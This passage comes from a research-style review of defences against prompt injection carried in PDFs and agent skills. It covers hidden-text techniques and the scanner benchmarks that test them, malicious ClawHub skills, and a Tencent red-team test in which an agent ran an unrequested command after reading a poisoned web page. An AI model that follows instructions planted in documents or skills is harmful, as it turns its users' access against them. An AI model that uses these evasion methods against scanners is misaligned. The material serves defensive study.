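| Replacement text, a feature meant for accessibility | Ordinary words | The replacement |
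| Drawing commands in an unusual order | Columns that read normally | The same words in another order |

Wang's two-agent test used white type, one of the simplest of these techniques. The last three involve no hidden passage, so a filter that removes invisible text has nothing to remove. In one of Liu and Ming's illustrations, the page shows the word "SAFE" but some programs extract "FRAUD". Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested altered fonts on six platforms and misled most of the systems that extract text. The fonts did not mislead systems that used optical character recognition (OCR), which reads letters from an image of the page.

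Liu and Ming made 25 test PDFs, each with a different kind of mismatch, and ran them through 16 PDF tools. Every kind worked on at least one tool, and every tool was vulnerable to some of them. Nine kinds worked on Adobe Acrobat and 22 worked on PDFium, an open-source library.

In March 2026, Liu and Ming also submitted such PDFs to seven commercial AI services and asked for summaries or answers to questions. Depending on the service, between 12 and 21 of the 25 kinds of PDF led the model to report something that was not on the page. They counted a kind as successful if it worked in any of ten attempts, but most successful kinds worked at least eight times. When they removed the mismatch and kept everything else the same, none of 1,260 runs produced the false content. The planted text contained false statements but no instructions, so the study shows that such text can reach a model, but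 not whether the model would follow planted instructions.

### What a flattened file no longer shows

Converting a PDF to plain text, often called flattening, discards the colour, size and position of each word, along with any sign that the word was never visible. A text scanner can then judge only the wording. Murray (2025) points out in *PhantomLint* that this would cause false alarms on the article itself, which openly prints examples of malicious prompts. Such a scanner can also miss hidden text that sounds ordinary, such as a list of job skills in white type at the bottom of a CV.

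The scanner and the agent may receive different text from the same PDF. Murray found that pdftotext, a common extraction program, skipped text on a hidden layer that ChatGPT could read. Of the 25 kinds of mismatch Liu and Ming tested, 21 worked against GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's own service but only 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, although the model was nominally the same. None worked against Gemini's web chat in documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, apparently because it processed the pages as images, but 21 worked in a 120-page document. A clean scan of extracted text therefore applies to what the agent reads only if the scanner and the agent use the same extraction software and settings.

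### The CrackedPDFs benchmark

*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, July 2026) tested whether a scanner is better at detecting hidden instructions when it inspects a PDF before its text is extracted. The test used 29,322 PDFs generated from 4,983 one-page base documents, including invoices, memos, forms and syllabuses. Of the PDFs, 9,774 contain a hidden instruction and 19,548 are harmless. A program assembled the base documents from 14 templates and varied the fonts, margins and columns so that a detector could not succeed by recognising one layout.

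A second program poisoned a document by copying it and adding hidden text. It varied where the text was, how it was drawn and how it was stored in the file. Thienpreecha and Subramanian then checked that the added text stayed hidden on the page and that software could still extract it.

Many of the harmless files are matched copies, meant to resemble a poisoned file in everything except the malicious content. Without them, a detector might learn to recognise any file that a program had edited. Thienpreecha and Subramanian say little about how they made the copies, but what the test proves depends on whether the copies contain harmless hidden text. If they do, the detector has to recognise malicious wording; otherwise, it can identify the poisoned file just by detecting hidden text.

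The dataset keeps all versions of a base document in the same part, whether training, validation or test. Otherwise a detector could memorise an invoice during training and then spot the poisoned version by what had changed. The test part has 2,919 files, made up of 973 poisoned files, their 973 matched copies and 973 other harmless files.

### A detector that uses structure and text

The main detector in the study is a hybrid that uses both the PDF's structure and its extracted words. The structural features measure things like how much of the text is off the page, white, tiny or invisible. A cleaning step removes known traces of the dataset's construction from the words before they are also converted to numbers. A trained model then uses all the numbers to compute a score for the PDF.

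| | Detector flagged it | Detector passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned PDFs | 971 | 2 | 973 |
| Harmless PDFs | 78 | 1,868 | 1,946 |

The hybrid had a recall of 99.8% and a false positive rate of 4.0%. Meta's PromptGuard, run on the extracted text, caught about 245 of the 973 poisoned files, a recall of 25.2%. Its other published scores imply about 38 false alarms, half as many as the hybrid raised.

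This comparison does not show how much the structural evidence helped, because the hybrid had trained on CrackedPDFs files and PromptGuard had not. Two models trained on structure alone did poorly, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.502 and 0.651. A scanner that flagged every file in this test would score 0.5, barely less than the weaker model. The hybrid scored 0.960, so the text must have helped a great deal. A model trained on the same cleaned text without the structure would show what the structure adds, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not report one.

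The hybrid's reported accuracy on the poisoned files and their matched copies was 95.9%, which implies that at least 77 of the 78 false alarms came from matched copies. The false positive rate was therefore about 8% on those copies and close to zero on the other harmless files. The hybrid also gave every poisoned file a higher score than its matched copy. In normal use, however, a scanner has no matched copy for comparison and must apply one threshold to every file.

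### A perfect score based on the wrong evidence

Thienpreecha and Subramanian also trained a model on the extracted text alone, using a standard method that gives more weight to distinctive words. The model classified every test file correctly. When they checked which words carried the most weight, they found traces of how the dataset was built.

The program that poisoned the files wrapped each hidden instruction in a fixed marker so that the researchers could check whether the text survived extraction. Only the poisoned files contained the marker, so a model could get a perfect score by looking for it. Real attackers would not add this marker, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian rejected the result as evidence of detection. Keeping related files together could not have prevented the problem, because the marker was in both the training and test files.

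An audit of the hybrid found no sign that it relied on the marker, but its inputs may have included another possible trace of the poisoning program, "artifact wrappers". The paper says that training excluded a flag for these wrappers, yet it lists a count of them among the example features.

The researchers also checked the result by shuffling the labels at random and retraining the models. The hybrid's F1 score fell to 0.500, and its ability to rank poisoned files above harmless ones fell to chance. The original score is therefore unlikely to have come from a flaw in the procedure, such as test answers leaking into training. But the check cannot rule out shortcuts, because shuffling also breaks the link between the marker and the label. The rejected text-only model would probably have fallen to chance as well.

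### Hiding methods missing from the training data

Thienpreecha and Subramanian also left whole families of hiding methods out of training and then tested the hybrid on them. It still did well on several but failed on acrostics, in which selected letters of ordinary-looking text spell out a message. It scored the poisoned acrostic file above the matched copy in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than chance. For text hidden in tiny characters, it ranked every pair correctly but had a low F1 score against the full set of harmless files, so its threshold did not carry over to this family.

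An attacker who knows which scanner is in use can search for such gaps. Attackers who adapt to a published injection defence have often defeated it, even when it had stopped nearly all fixed attacks. In the most recent such test, from November 2026, adaptive attacks reached average success rates of about 92% against 21 defence configurations for web agents (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*). CrackedPDFs has no adaptive attacks.

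*ResumeShield* (2026), a small study of CVs, suggests that rewording an instruction may not help an attacker evade detection if the text is also hidden. Its detector caught every instruction with familiar wording and 88.9% of reworded ones. The four it missed were all in visible text. It caught every hidden one because hidden text in a CV is suspicious whatever it says. An attacker would then have to choose between hiding the text, which triggers the scanner, and leaving it visible, which may alert a recruiter. The evidence is thin, with only eight documents for each hiding technique, and visible text carries no risk of alerting a recruiter if nobody reads the CV.

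### How many alerts would be real

A third of the CrackedPDFs test files are poisoned. Suppose instead that a company receives one poisoned PDF in every 10,000. The hybrid would almost certainly flag it, along with 4.0% of the 9,999 harmless files, or about 400. The general formula is:

Share of alerts that are real = (recall × share poisoned) / (recall × share poisoned + false positive rate × share harmless)

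With the test's numbers, this gives (0.998 × 0.0001) / (0.998 × 0.0001 + 0.0401 × 0.9999), or about 0.0025, so only about one alert in 400 would be real.

| Poisoned files | Real alerts per 10,000 files | False alerts per 10,000 files | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 3, as in the test | 3,327 | 267 | 93% |
| One in 100 | 100 | 397 | 20% |
| One in 1,000 | 10 | 400 | 2.4% |
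| One in 10,000 | 1 | 401 | 0.25% |

The 4.0% false-alarm rate depends on the mix of files, because half of the harmless test files were matched copies. If a company's ordinary PDFs all resembled those copies, the rate would be 8% and about one alert in 800 would be real. If they resembled the other harmless files, where the hybrid raised at most one false alarm in 973 files, at least one alert in 11 could be real.

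Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that looks only for structural signs of a mismatch and ran it on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers. Its rule for unusual fonts flagged 0.24% of the web files and 6.81% of the papers. They opened 30 of the flagged files and found them all harmless. Most were made with TeX, typesetting software popular with scientists, which often leaves out the table that matches codes to letters. A rule that raises few alerts in an accounts department could therefore raise many at a university. Liu and Ming recommend using their scanner to select files for a closer check, not to block them. When they tried it on seven samples from another toolkit, it missed two, which relied on metadata and invisible Unicode characters.

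### Comparing the page with the extracted text

PhantomLint, Murray's tool from August 2025, first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble any of ten stock phrases from known attacks. For each match, it makes an image of the part of the page where the passage should be and reads the image with OCR. It raises an alert only if the suspicious words are missing from the image. Visible examples in an article about prompt injection therefore cause no alert, and the tool does not need to know how an attacker hid the text. It found the hidden text in all 26 documents that Murray made to cover the known hiding methods.

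Murray then ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. It flagged three (0.09%), all false alarms caused by OCR errors. At that rate, if one file in 10,000 were poisoned and the tool caught it, about one alert in ten would be real. Murray does not report a separate search of these papers for hidden prompts the tool might have missed.

PhantomLint also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that Murray collected, most of which were CVs and research papers. It raised no alert on six documents whose instructions were visible. However, Murray had found most of the documents by searching the web for well-known attack phrases, some of which are also on the tool's list. The perfect result is therefore weak evidence of how well the tool detects instructions with unfamiliar wording. Some of the hidden text was defensive. One paper, for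 example, contained a phrase meant to expose reviewers who let an AI write their reviews.

The comparison is slow. PhantomLint took 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop, while Liu and Ming's structural scanner needed less than a third of a second per paper on a faster computer.

### Hidden text in real CVs

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) reports the largest test on real files, covering 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ. The first detector uses rules about size, colour and visible ink to find text that a reader could not see, then uses GPT-5 to check whether that text is an attempt at manipulation. The second uses GPT-5 to compare images of the pages with the extracted text and identify what is missing from the images.

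The researchers compared the two detectors on 62,029 CVs and checked samples of the results by hand.

| Result | CVs | Checked by hand | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the first flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the second flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these checks, they estimated a precision of 86.1% for the first detector and 92.7% for the second. The first detector's false alarms included decorative text in the background colour and fragments of watermarks. The second sometimes flagged visible text as hidden.

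Recall is much less certain. Finding no manipulation in 100 unflagged CVs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, or about 1,800 of the 61,151. The detectors together found roughly 720, so they could have missed more than they caught.

The first detector flagged about 1% of the CVs in the whole collection. More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained hidden information, usually a list of skills, but no instruction. In plain text, such a list looks like a normal part of a CV. In a sample of 10,000 CVs that included 100 manipulated ones, PromptGuard caught five and raised six false alarms. Another text-based detector, DataSentinel, caught 87 but also flagged nearly all the harmless CVs. PromptGuard's recall was five times as high on CrackedPDFs, where every poisoned file contained an instruction.

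*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), Duke University's account of the study, reports that the number of manipulated CVs rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Their share fell over the same period, from about 1.5% to 1.0% in the more recent of the study's two datasets, so the increase came from a growing number of applications. Kingery adds that some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text. The researchers did not test whether the hidden text changed any hiring decisions.

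HireEZ now uses both detectors. The first takes 1.35 seconds and costs a hundredth of a cent per CV, and the second takes 25 seconds and costs 1.3 cents. Running the second only on files the first flagged would save money, but in this study it would have missed the 41 manipulated CVs that only the second found.

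## Scanners for agent skills on public registries

Unlike a CV, a skill is supposed to contain instructions for an AI system, so a scanner has to work out whether they are harmful. Many skills also contain code that the scanner has to check.

### What a skill contains

Every skill has a SKILL.md file that explains in ordinary language what the skill does, when to use it and what steps to follow. The skill's folder may also contain scripts, images, reference material and a list of the access the skill needs. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) explain in *ClawHub Security Signals* that an agent loads the full instructions into its context when the skill's description seems useful for the task. The agent then follows them and may also run the scripts. The document thus works as a program for the model. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that an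 installed skill has all of the agent's authority.

Most skills contain no scripts. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from GitHub and three registries for *Context Matters*. They found scripts in 44.1% of the skills on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw assistant, and in 12% to 16% of those from the other sources.

Like a PDF, a skill can look different to a person and to a model. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Lie*, put malicious instructions in an HTML comment in a skill file. The comment disappears when the file is displayed as a formatted page but stays in the raw text that the model receives. When asked only to format some code, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air both proposed or mentioned tools for reading private data. The published results give a single yes or no for each model and condition, so they show that the attack can work but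 not how often.

### The malicious skills of early 2026

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2 February 2026) reported that the company, which checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, had detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills within a few days. It found that attackers were using skills disguised as helpful automation to distribute password stealers, backdoors and remote-control programs. According to the software security company Socket, VirusTotal had analysed 3,016 skills and traced 314 malicious ones to a single publisher. VirusTotal wrote that "the malware is the workflow", because a skill's file can be harmless in itself but tell the agent to download and run something else.

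SC Media reported that Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 (about 12%) malicious. Koi linked 335 of these to one campaign, so the 12% shows how much of the registry a single group could fill but is weak evidence of how many publishers were dishonest. Koi later raised its count to 824 as the registry grew, and Antiy's *ClawHavoc* gives a total of at least 1,184 over ClawHub's history. The companies counted at different times and used their own criteria, so these figures can't be used to measure growth.

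### How ClawHub and Skills.sh check submissions

In February 2026 OpenClaw began checking every skill on ClawHub with VirusTotal. ClawHub packed the skill into a ZIP file and computed its hash. If VirusTotal had no analysis for that hash, ClawHub uploaded the whole package. A language model then read SKILL.md and the files it referred to and summarised what they did. ClawHub approved skills that the model judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw warned that this was "not a silver bullet", since a harmful instruction in plain language does not match any virus signature.

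ClawHub has since changed its scanners. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, by late November 2026 it combined three sources of evidence:

- SkillSpector, from NVIDIA, looks for risky instructions and excessive access.
- A.I.G, from Tencent, looks for vulnerability patterns in the instructions.
- ClawScan, ClawHub's own system, reviews everything and asks whether the skill's description, requested access and actual content fit together.

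In September OpenClaw still listed VirusTotal as well, so two skills with the same status may have gone through different checks. A "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk, and OpenClaw tells users not to treat it as a guarantee. A.I.G cannot inspect compiled Python files, so for now ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them. This is sensible, because a scan that skipped those files could produce a misleading "Pass".

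Skills.sh, run by the software company Vercel, publishes reports from the security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk on each skill's page. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, the site hides skills flagged as malicious from search results and warns users who open one directly. On 9 October, Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026) passed a skill for updating software packages but noted that it runs commands and reads outside text that could contain an injection.

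ClawHub gives users its own copy of a skill, whereas Skills.sh fetches the files from GitHub at installation. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills, on Skills.sh and a similar registry, that depended on seven abandoned GitHub repositories. An outsider could have taken over each repository by registering its old account name. Users had downloaded one of the skills 2,032 times. An attacker could have replaced such a skill after it passed a scan, and users would then have installed files that the scan had not covered. As with AGENTS.md, comparing hashes would reveal the change.

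### How rarely scanners agree

Holzbauer and colleagues compared the three Skills.sh scanners with Cisco's open-source Skill Scanner and an analyser they built on GPT-5.3. Their data, from around March 2026, included 27,111 skills that all five had checked.

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share of the 27,111 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,709 | 69.0% |
| One | 6,032 | 22.2% |
| Two | 1,629 | 6.0% |
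| Three | 540 | 2.0% |
| Four | 168 | 0.6% |
| All five | 33 | 0.1% |

At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these skills (31.0%). The study also gives a rate of 19.29% for a larger group, with 12,004 of 62,219 skills on Skills.sh flagged. That rate probably counts only the registry's own three scanners, because the GPT-based analyser alone flagged 27.28% of the Skills.sh skills it checked.

Koc and colleagues found a similar pattern on ClawHub when they compared VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a set of pattern rules on 67,453 skills at the end of May 2026. At least one flagged 35,600 skills, and all three flagged 468. If they had flagged skills independently, all three would have flagged about 167, so they agreed more often than chance would predict, but the difference was small in absolute terms. A single scanner's flag rate can also vary widely between datasets. VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of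 the ClawHub skills in Holzbauer and colleagues' data, but only 7.75% of those in the May collection.

These counts cannot show which scanner is right, because nobody had established which skills were actually malicious. If only the 33 skills that all five scanners flagged were malicious, the other 8,369 would be false alarms, but if all 8,402 were malicious, most of them got past four of the five scanners.

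Two scanners can also disagree and both be right, because they inspect different things. VirusTotal mainly looks for known malware in a skill's files, while SkillSpector checks the skill's instructions and the access it requests. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally labelled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. SkillSpector also flagged 13,633 skills that ClawHub considered clean. One of them openly uses the user's existing login to copy meeting notes to the user's computer. SkillSpector gave this skill its highest risk score because it has a lot of access, although nothing suggested that it misused that access.

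GPT-5.5 assigned nearly all of the ClawHub labels after receiving the scanners' results, so the labels are not an independent check on the scanners' accuracy. A scanner that influenced the labels would look more accurate than it was. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, acknowledge this and propose that people review the disputed cases.

### Judging a skill with its repository

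A skill that reads access keys may look suspicious by itself but make sense in a project for managing cloud servers. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore tested whether flagged skills still looked dangerous alongside the rest of their GitHub project. They randomly sampled 3,000 skills that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-based analyser rated high-risk, and could copy the repositories for 2,887. A language model compared each skill with the project's README and up to three of its files to assess how well the skill matched the project and whether the project itself appeared malicious.

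Only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious. Holzbauer and colleagues conclude that scanners can greatly overestimate the number of malicious skills when they examine each skill in isolation. Two researchers also read 18 of the repositories and judged them all benign, but with a sample that small, up to about 15% of the repositories could still be malicious.

The study gives good reason to think that many flags are false alarms, but the 0.52% figure does not show that more than 99% are. A case remained suspicious only if the skill matched the project's code and the project as a whole looked suspicious. A malicious skill added to an innocent project would not meet that definition, so the test was better suited to finding malicious projects than malicious skills. An attacker who controls a repository can also write a README that makes the skill's behaviour seem reasonable. The sample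 left out ClawHub, where the February wave took place, because its skills had no GitHub repository to compare them with.

### A test with labelled skills

Measuring recall and false alarms requires skills already known to be malicious or benign. In November 2026, *The Devil Wears Markdown* reported a test on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills from public collections. The last row of the table shows the researchers' own method.

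| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 of 80 | 17 of 60 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| YARA pattern rules | 73 of 80 | 49 of 60 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, default | 73 of 80 | 33 of 60 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 68 of 80 | 40 of 60 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Combined method | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

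Adding a small language model, Qwen3 8B, made Cisco's scanner worse on both measures. The researchers also changed how they read the results, which may account for part of the difference. With the default scanner, they counted a skill as malicious if it triggered a single alert, but with the language model they used the scanner's own verdict of safe or unsafe. *SkillSentry*, by contrast, reports that a language model raised the scanner's recall from 44.7% to 96.2% on MalSkillBench, a collection that also supplied some of the skills in the Qwen3 test. The false positive rate rose too, from 13.1% to 38.8%.

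The combined method starts by checking the skill's files against 58,674 pattern rules. Claude Opus 4.8 then tries out the skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes. It is allowed to take only harmless steps, and it records any dangerous instruction it skips. Finally, a group of language-model agents led by Qwen3.5 122B weighs the evidence against the skill's stated purpose.

Before that last step, a fixed formula turns the sandbox evidence into a score:

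Score = min(100, strongest pattern + 0.1 × sum of the other patterns + bonus)

Each pattern is a type of suspicious behaviour with its own score, which is higher if the behaviour occurred than if the skill only asked for it. The bonus adds up to 15 points for independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a skill's files contain an instruction with a severity of 70 that the agent did not carry out. The method multiplies 70 by 0.7, giving 49. A milder action that did occur, with a score of 40, adds 4 points. The total before any bonus is 53, which is above the threshold of 35 for malicious behaviour.

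The sandbox evidence helped most. The language models caught 54 malicious skills and raised 21 false alarms when they had only the skills' content. Adding sandbox evidence increased the number caught to 63 and reduced false alarms to five. Adding the pattern rules as well increased the number caught to 68, with no additional false alarms. With the rules but no sandbox evidence, the models caught only 28.

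A verdict alone is a poor record because it can leave out conflicting evidence. In one false alarm, a skill for looking up research included instructions to install a vendor's program with a command that downloads and runs a script. The skill's sandbox score was 27.5, below the threshold. The method's report listed the command as a harmless setup step in one finding and as remote code execution in another. The final verdict was malicious, with a score of 92 out of 100.

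The advantage over Cisco's scanner may come partly from the much larger models. The final stage could also look up online reports about malicious skills, which might have covered some of the public test samples. Some skills were labelled benign without anyone checking them, so a few of the alerts counted as false alarms may have been correct. If 1% of a registry's skills were malicious, about one in 11 alerts from the combined method would point to a malicious skill, compared with one in 61 from Cisco's default scanner.

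### Flags on the wrong content

A scanner can flag a malicious skill without detecting anything malicious in it. *MMSKILLRISK* (September 2026) illustrates this with 36 altered versions of 28 clean skills that contained teaching images, such as annotated screenshots. Each version had a malicious instruction disguised as part of an image, for example as a footnote or an interface label. SKILL.md directed the agent to that part of the image but did not mention the harmful action.

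The attack led the agent to attempt the unauthorised action in 43.1% of cases across nine combinations of model and agent program. The rate ranged from 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 81.5% for GPT-5.6-sol in Codex. When the researchers put the same instruction in SKILL.md as plain text, the overall rate was 26.7%.

They then ran five scanners, with default settings, on both sets of skills. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

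| Scanner | Clean skills flagged | Altered skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 1 of 28 (3.6%) | 1 of 36 (2.8%) |
| SkillFortify | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 2 of 36 (5.6%) |
| AgentVerus Scanner | 3 of 28 (10.7%) | 3 of 36 (8.3%) |
| GoPlus AgentGuard | 3 of 28 (10.7%) | 3 of 36 (8.3%) |
| ClawGuard Auditor | 4 of 28 (14.3%) | 4 of 36 (11.1%) |

Every scanner flagged the same number of skills in the clean and altered sets. The researchers compared the alerts by hand and found that most concerned content already in the clean versions. If they had tested only the altered skills, ClawGuard would have appeared to detect 11.1% of the attacks. Comparison with the clean versions, which served as controls like the matched copies in the CrackedPDFs test, shows that it probably detected few or none. These scanners mainly read text and code, so they did not inspect instructions in images.

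The same thing may have happened in the test of 80 malicious skills. Cisco's default scanner flagged 55% of the benign skills, and the typical skill in both groups triggered one alert. If the malicious skills contained as much ordinary content that triggers alerts as the benign ones, the scanner would have flagged about 44 of the 80 without detecting anything harmful. A tester can check for this by recording which passage or file caused each alert and comparing it with the malicious content.

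### Running a task with and without the skill

*SkillSentry* compares an agent's runs with and without a skill. First, a language model works out from the skill's description what the skill needs in order to do its job. The model then reads the files for behaviour that might go beyond that and designs a test for each suspicion. The agent performs the same task four times, with and without the skill, both in an ordinary simulated environment and in a copy that contains bait, such as a fake password file.

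One of the tested skills was described as deleting temporary files only after the user confirmed. Skill Vetter, a scanner that uses a language model to read the package, accepted this description. SkillSentry placed marked files in the folder and ran the task without confirming anything. The files disappeared only when the skill was active, and repeating the deletion test gave the same result. This is strong evidence that the skill caused the deletion, but it does not show whether the developer intended harm or made a mistake. Whether an effect counts as a violation also depends on a language model's judgement of what the skill's job requires.

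The researchers measured error rates on two collections of both harmful and clean skills. Each table cell lists recall, then the false positive rate.

| Scanner | SkillTrustBench | MalSkillBench |
|---|---|---|
| SkillSentry | 96.1%, 4.2% | 94.7%, 2.3% |
| Skill Vetter, run in OpenClaw | 97.5%, 49.5% | 98.7%, 3.9% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 97.0%, 53.7% | 96.2%, 38.8% |

SkillSentry's main advantage is fewer false alarms. On MalSkillBench, however, Skill Vetter caught more harmful skills with only slightly more false alarms, so the extra work of running a skill does not always give better results. On a third collection, which contains only harmful skills, SkillSentry caught 99.5% and Skill Vetter 89.0%.

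When SkillSentry no longer ran the agent without the skill for comparison, its average false positive rate rose from 3.2% to 10.0%, because it then attributed to the skill things the agent would have done anyway. The size of the benefit from these comparison runs is uncertain because the test groups may have been small. The 10.0% averages rates of 8% and 12%, which would fit two and three false alarms in groups of only 25 skills.

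SkillSentry can confirm only behaviour that its tests target. Without the step that reads a skill's files for suspicious behaviour, recall fell to 8% on SkillTrustBench and 4% on MalSkillBench, because ordinary tasks rarely triggered the hidden behaviour. A skill that fetches its harmful instructions weeks after installation could escape detection, since neither its files nor the test runs would contain them. If a run does not reach the suspected behaviour, SkillSentry reports the case as unresolved, and the registry has to decide whether to publish the skill. Researchers have also shown that attackers can rewrite malicious skills to evade scanners.

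On a sample of 200 skills, SkillSentry took an average of 119 seconds and about 188,000 tokens of model input per skill. Cisco's default scanner took less than four seconds and used no language model. At SkillSentry's speed, checking the 67,453 ClawHub skills in Koc and colleagues' collection one at a time would take about 93 days. Running many tests in parallel would take less time but use just as many tokens, so a registry might reserve such tests for skills that request powerful access or that faster scanners disagree about.

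## 14,560 recorded runs from document to action

SkillSentry tests one suspicion about one skill at a time. In August 2026, Zhuque Lab, a security team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, recorded attacks on a much larger scale. *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* covers 14,560 runs, following each from the planted content an agent read to the action it then attempted. Between 5% and 6% of the runs fully succeeded.

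DeepSeek Harness is an open-source program for building agents, and it logs each step they take. DeepSeek labels it a developer preview and warns in its policy that an agent may follow commands embedded in what it reads, according to the software vendor Hyrax. The lab ran it with the model deepseek-v4-flash and no extra protections switched on, so the results apply to an agent with little besides the model to stop an attack.

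The lab used its own testing tool, A.I.G, and announced in the same article that the tool's new injection tests would come out in September. It therefore had an interest in showing that such tests find problems, although it published anonymised code and data.

### How the logs connect a document to an action

The lab gave the agent six source tools, which returned web pages, documents, emails, knowledge-base entries, skills and chat messages. It also gave the agent eight simulated action tools, including ones for sending email, running commands, submitting forms and transferring money. When the agent called an action tool, the tool recorded its own name, the details the agent supplied and the time, then returned an invented result. No email or payment left the test machine, but the agent loop, the model and the session log were real.

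Each session log lists, in order, the user's request, the model's messages, every tool call and every tool result. A.I.G turned each log into a single trace that marks where planted content came in and where the agent called an action tool. A reader can see, for example, that a poisoned web page arrived at one step and a command followed at a later one.

That order does not prove that the page caused the command. The lab reports no runs on matched harmless copies, and its "baseline" is an undisguised instruction, which is itself an attack. The results therefore don't show how often the agent would have called an action tool without an attack. But an agent asked only to summarise a page has little reason to send email, and coincidence is unlikely when the address also matches the attacker's.

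The number of runs comes from combining every option with every other:

16 channels × 2 file modes × 35 goals = 1,120 test cases

1,120 test cases × 13 attack methods = 14,560 runs

The channels include web pages, email headers, code comments, spreadsheets, calendars and skills. In text mode, the lab put the planted words into a text version of the item. In file mode, it built or altered a real file and used software to extract the contents. Of the 35 goals, 32 required a sensitive action, and three only required the agent to put a canary in its answer. The attack methods were the undisguised instruction and 12 ways of rewording or disguising it.

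These numbers work out to one run per combination. The rate for one channel in one mode is therefore based on 455 runs, and the rate for one attack method in one mode on 560. Each rate is an average over many different attacks and does not measure how often any single attack would work if repeated.

### What the lab counted as success

Two judges assessed every trace. The rule-based judge checked for fixed signs, such as a call to an action tool, details that matched the attacker's goal, the canary, or a refusal in the final answer. The second judge was a language model. It read the whole trace, the user's task and the attacker's goal, then classified the result as full success, partial success or failure.

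| Outcome | Meaning | Rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | The agent took the intended action with the right details, or gave the intended answer | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Partial success | The planted text had a visible effect, but the agent did not complete the goal | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Sensitive action triggered | The agent called an action tool | 4.4% | – |
| Content delivered, goal not reached | The planted text entered the context without an identifiable effect | 21.6% | – |

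No run counts as both a full and a partial success, so by the rules the attack had some effect in 7.6% of runs. The 641 sensitive actions overlap with both groups, and adding them would count some runs twice. Full success can be more common than sensitive actions because three of the goals required no action.

The other 92.4% of runs are harder to interpret. The 21.6% with delivered content appear to belong to this group, which leaves 70.8%. The lab's article does not divide those between runs in which the agent openly refused and runs in which the planted text never reached the model. If the text never reached the model in any of them, only 29.2% of the runs tested its resistance, and the attacks fully succeeded in about 19% of those (5.6 / 29.2). If the agent refused in all of them, every run tested the model and the attacks fully succeeded in only 5.6%, which makes the model look much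 stronger.

### One run from web page to command

The lab describes one of the fully successful runs in enough detail to follow:

1. The user asked the agent to read a web page and summarise the quarterly updates on it.
2. A source tool returned the page. Its planted text presented an extra action as the follow-up to a process that had already finished.
3. DeepSeek Harness added the page to the model's next prompt.
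4. The model requested the command tool, which it did not need for a summary.
5. The simulated tool recorded a file operation on a test directory.
6. Both judges rated the run a full success.

The article illustrates this run with a picture of an agent deleting a company's business directory. The picture shows what the lab thinks an agent with more access might do. The deletion did not happen on any real server.

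The lab reports no scan in this chain. A scanner could have read the page between the second and third steps, but a search for hostile commands would find little in a passage that resembles a status report. The scanner would also need to read any text that plug-ins for DeepSeek Harness may attach to a tool result, because that text goes into the next prompt too.

A later check could have stopped the command before the fifth step. DeepSeek Harness lets developers install guards that examine each proposed tool call and can refuse it. Guards cannot approve calls, so code that runs afterwards cannot overturn a refusal. The lab recommends basing these checks on where the content came from, what the call would do and whether the user confirmed it.

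### Where the judges disagree

The two judges' totals for full success are close, but they diverge on particular methods. The lab publishes separate rates for six of the 13, including these four:

| Attack method | Text mode: rules | Text mode: language model | File mode: rules | File mode: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False completion, as in the web page above | 16.6% | 17.0% | 16.1% | 15.5% |
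| Obfuscation, which disguises the wording | 13.6% | 9.1% | 13.6% | 8.8% |
| Undisguised instruction | 5.5% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Splitting the instruction into pieces | 2.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 4.5% |

For obfuscation in text mode, the rules counted 76 successes and the language model counted 51. The lab explains that a rule can match because a canary, a target word or a key detail appears somewhere in the trace. As in Wang's canary test, an agent might quote the planted passage without following its instructions. Such a match is good evidence that the text reached the model and affected its output, but a reader has to check the surrounding messages to see whether the agent obeyed.

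Rules that search for an exact string can also miss a success if the agent carries out the goal in slightly different words. This may be why the language model found more successes than the rules did for split instructions in text mode. The language model also reported partial effects much more often, in 7.3% of runs compared with 2.0% for the rules.

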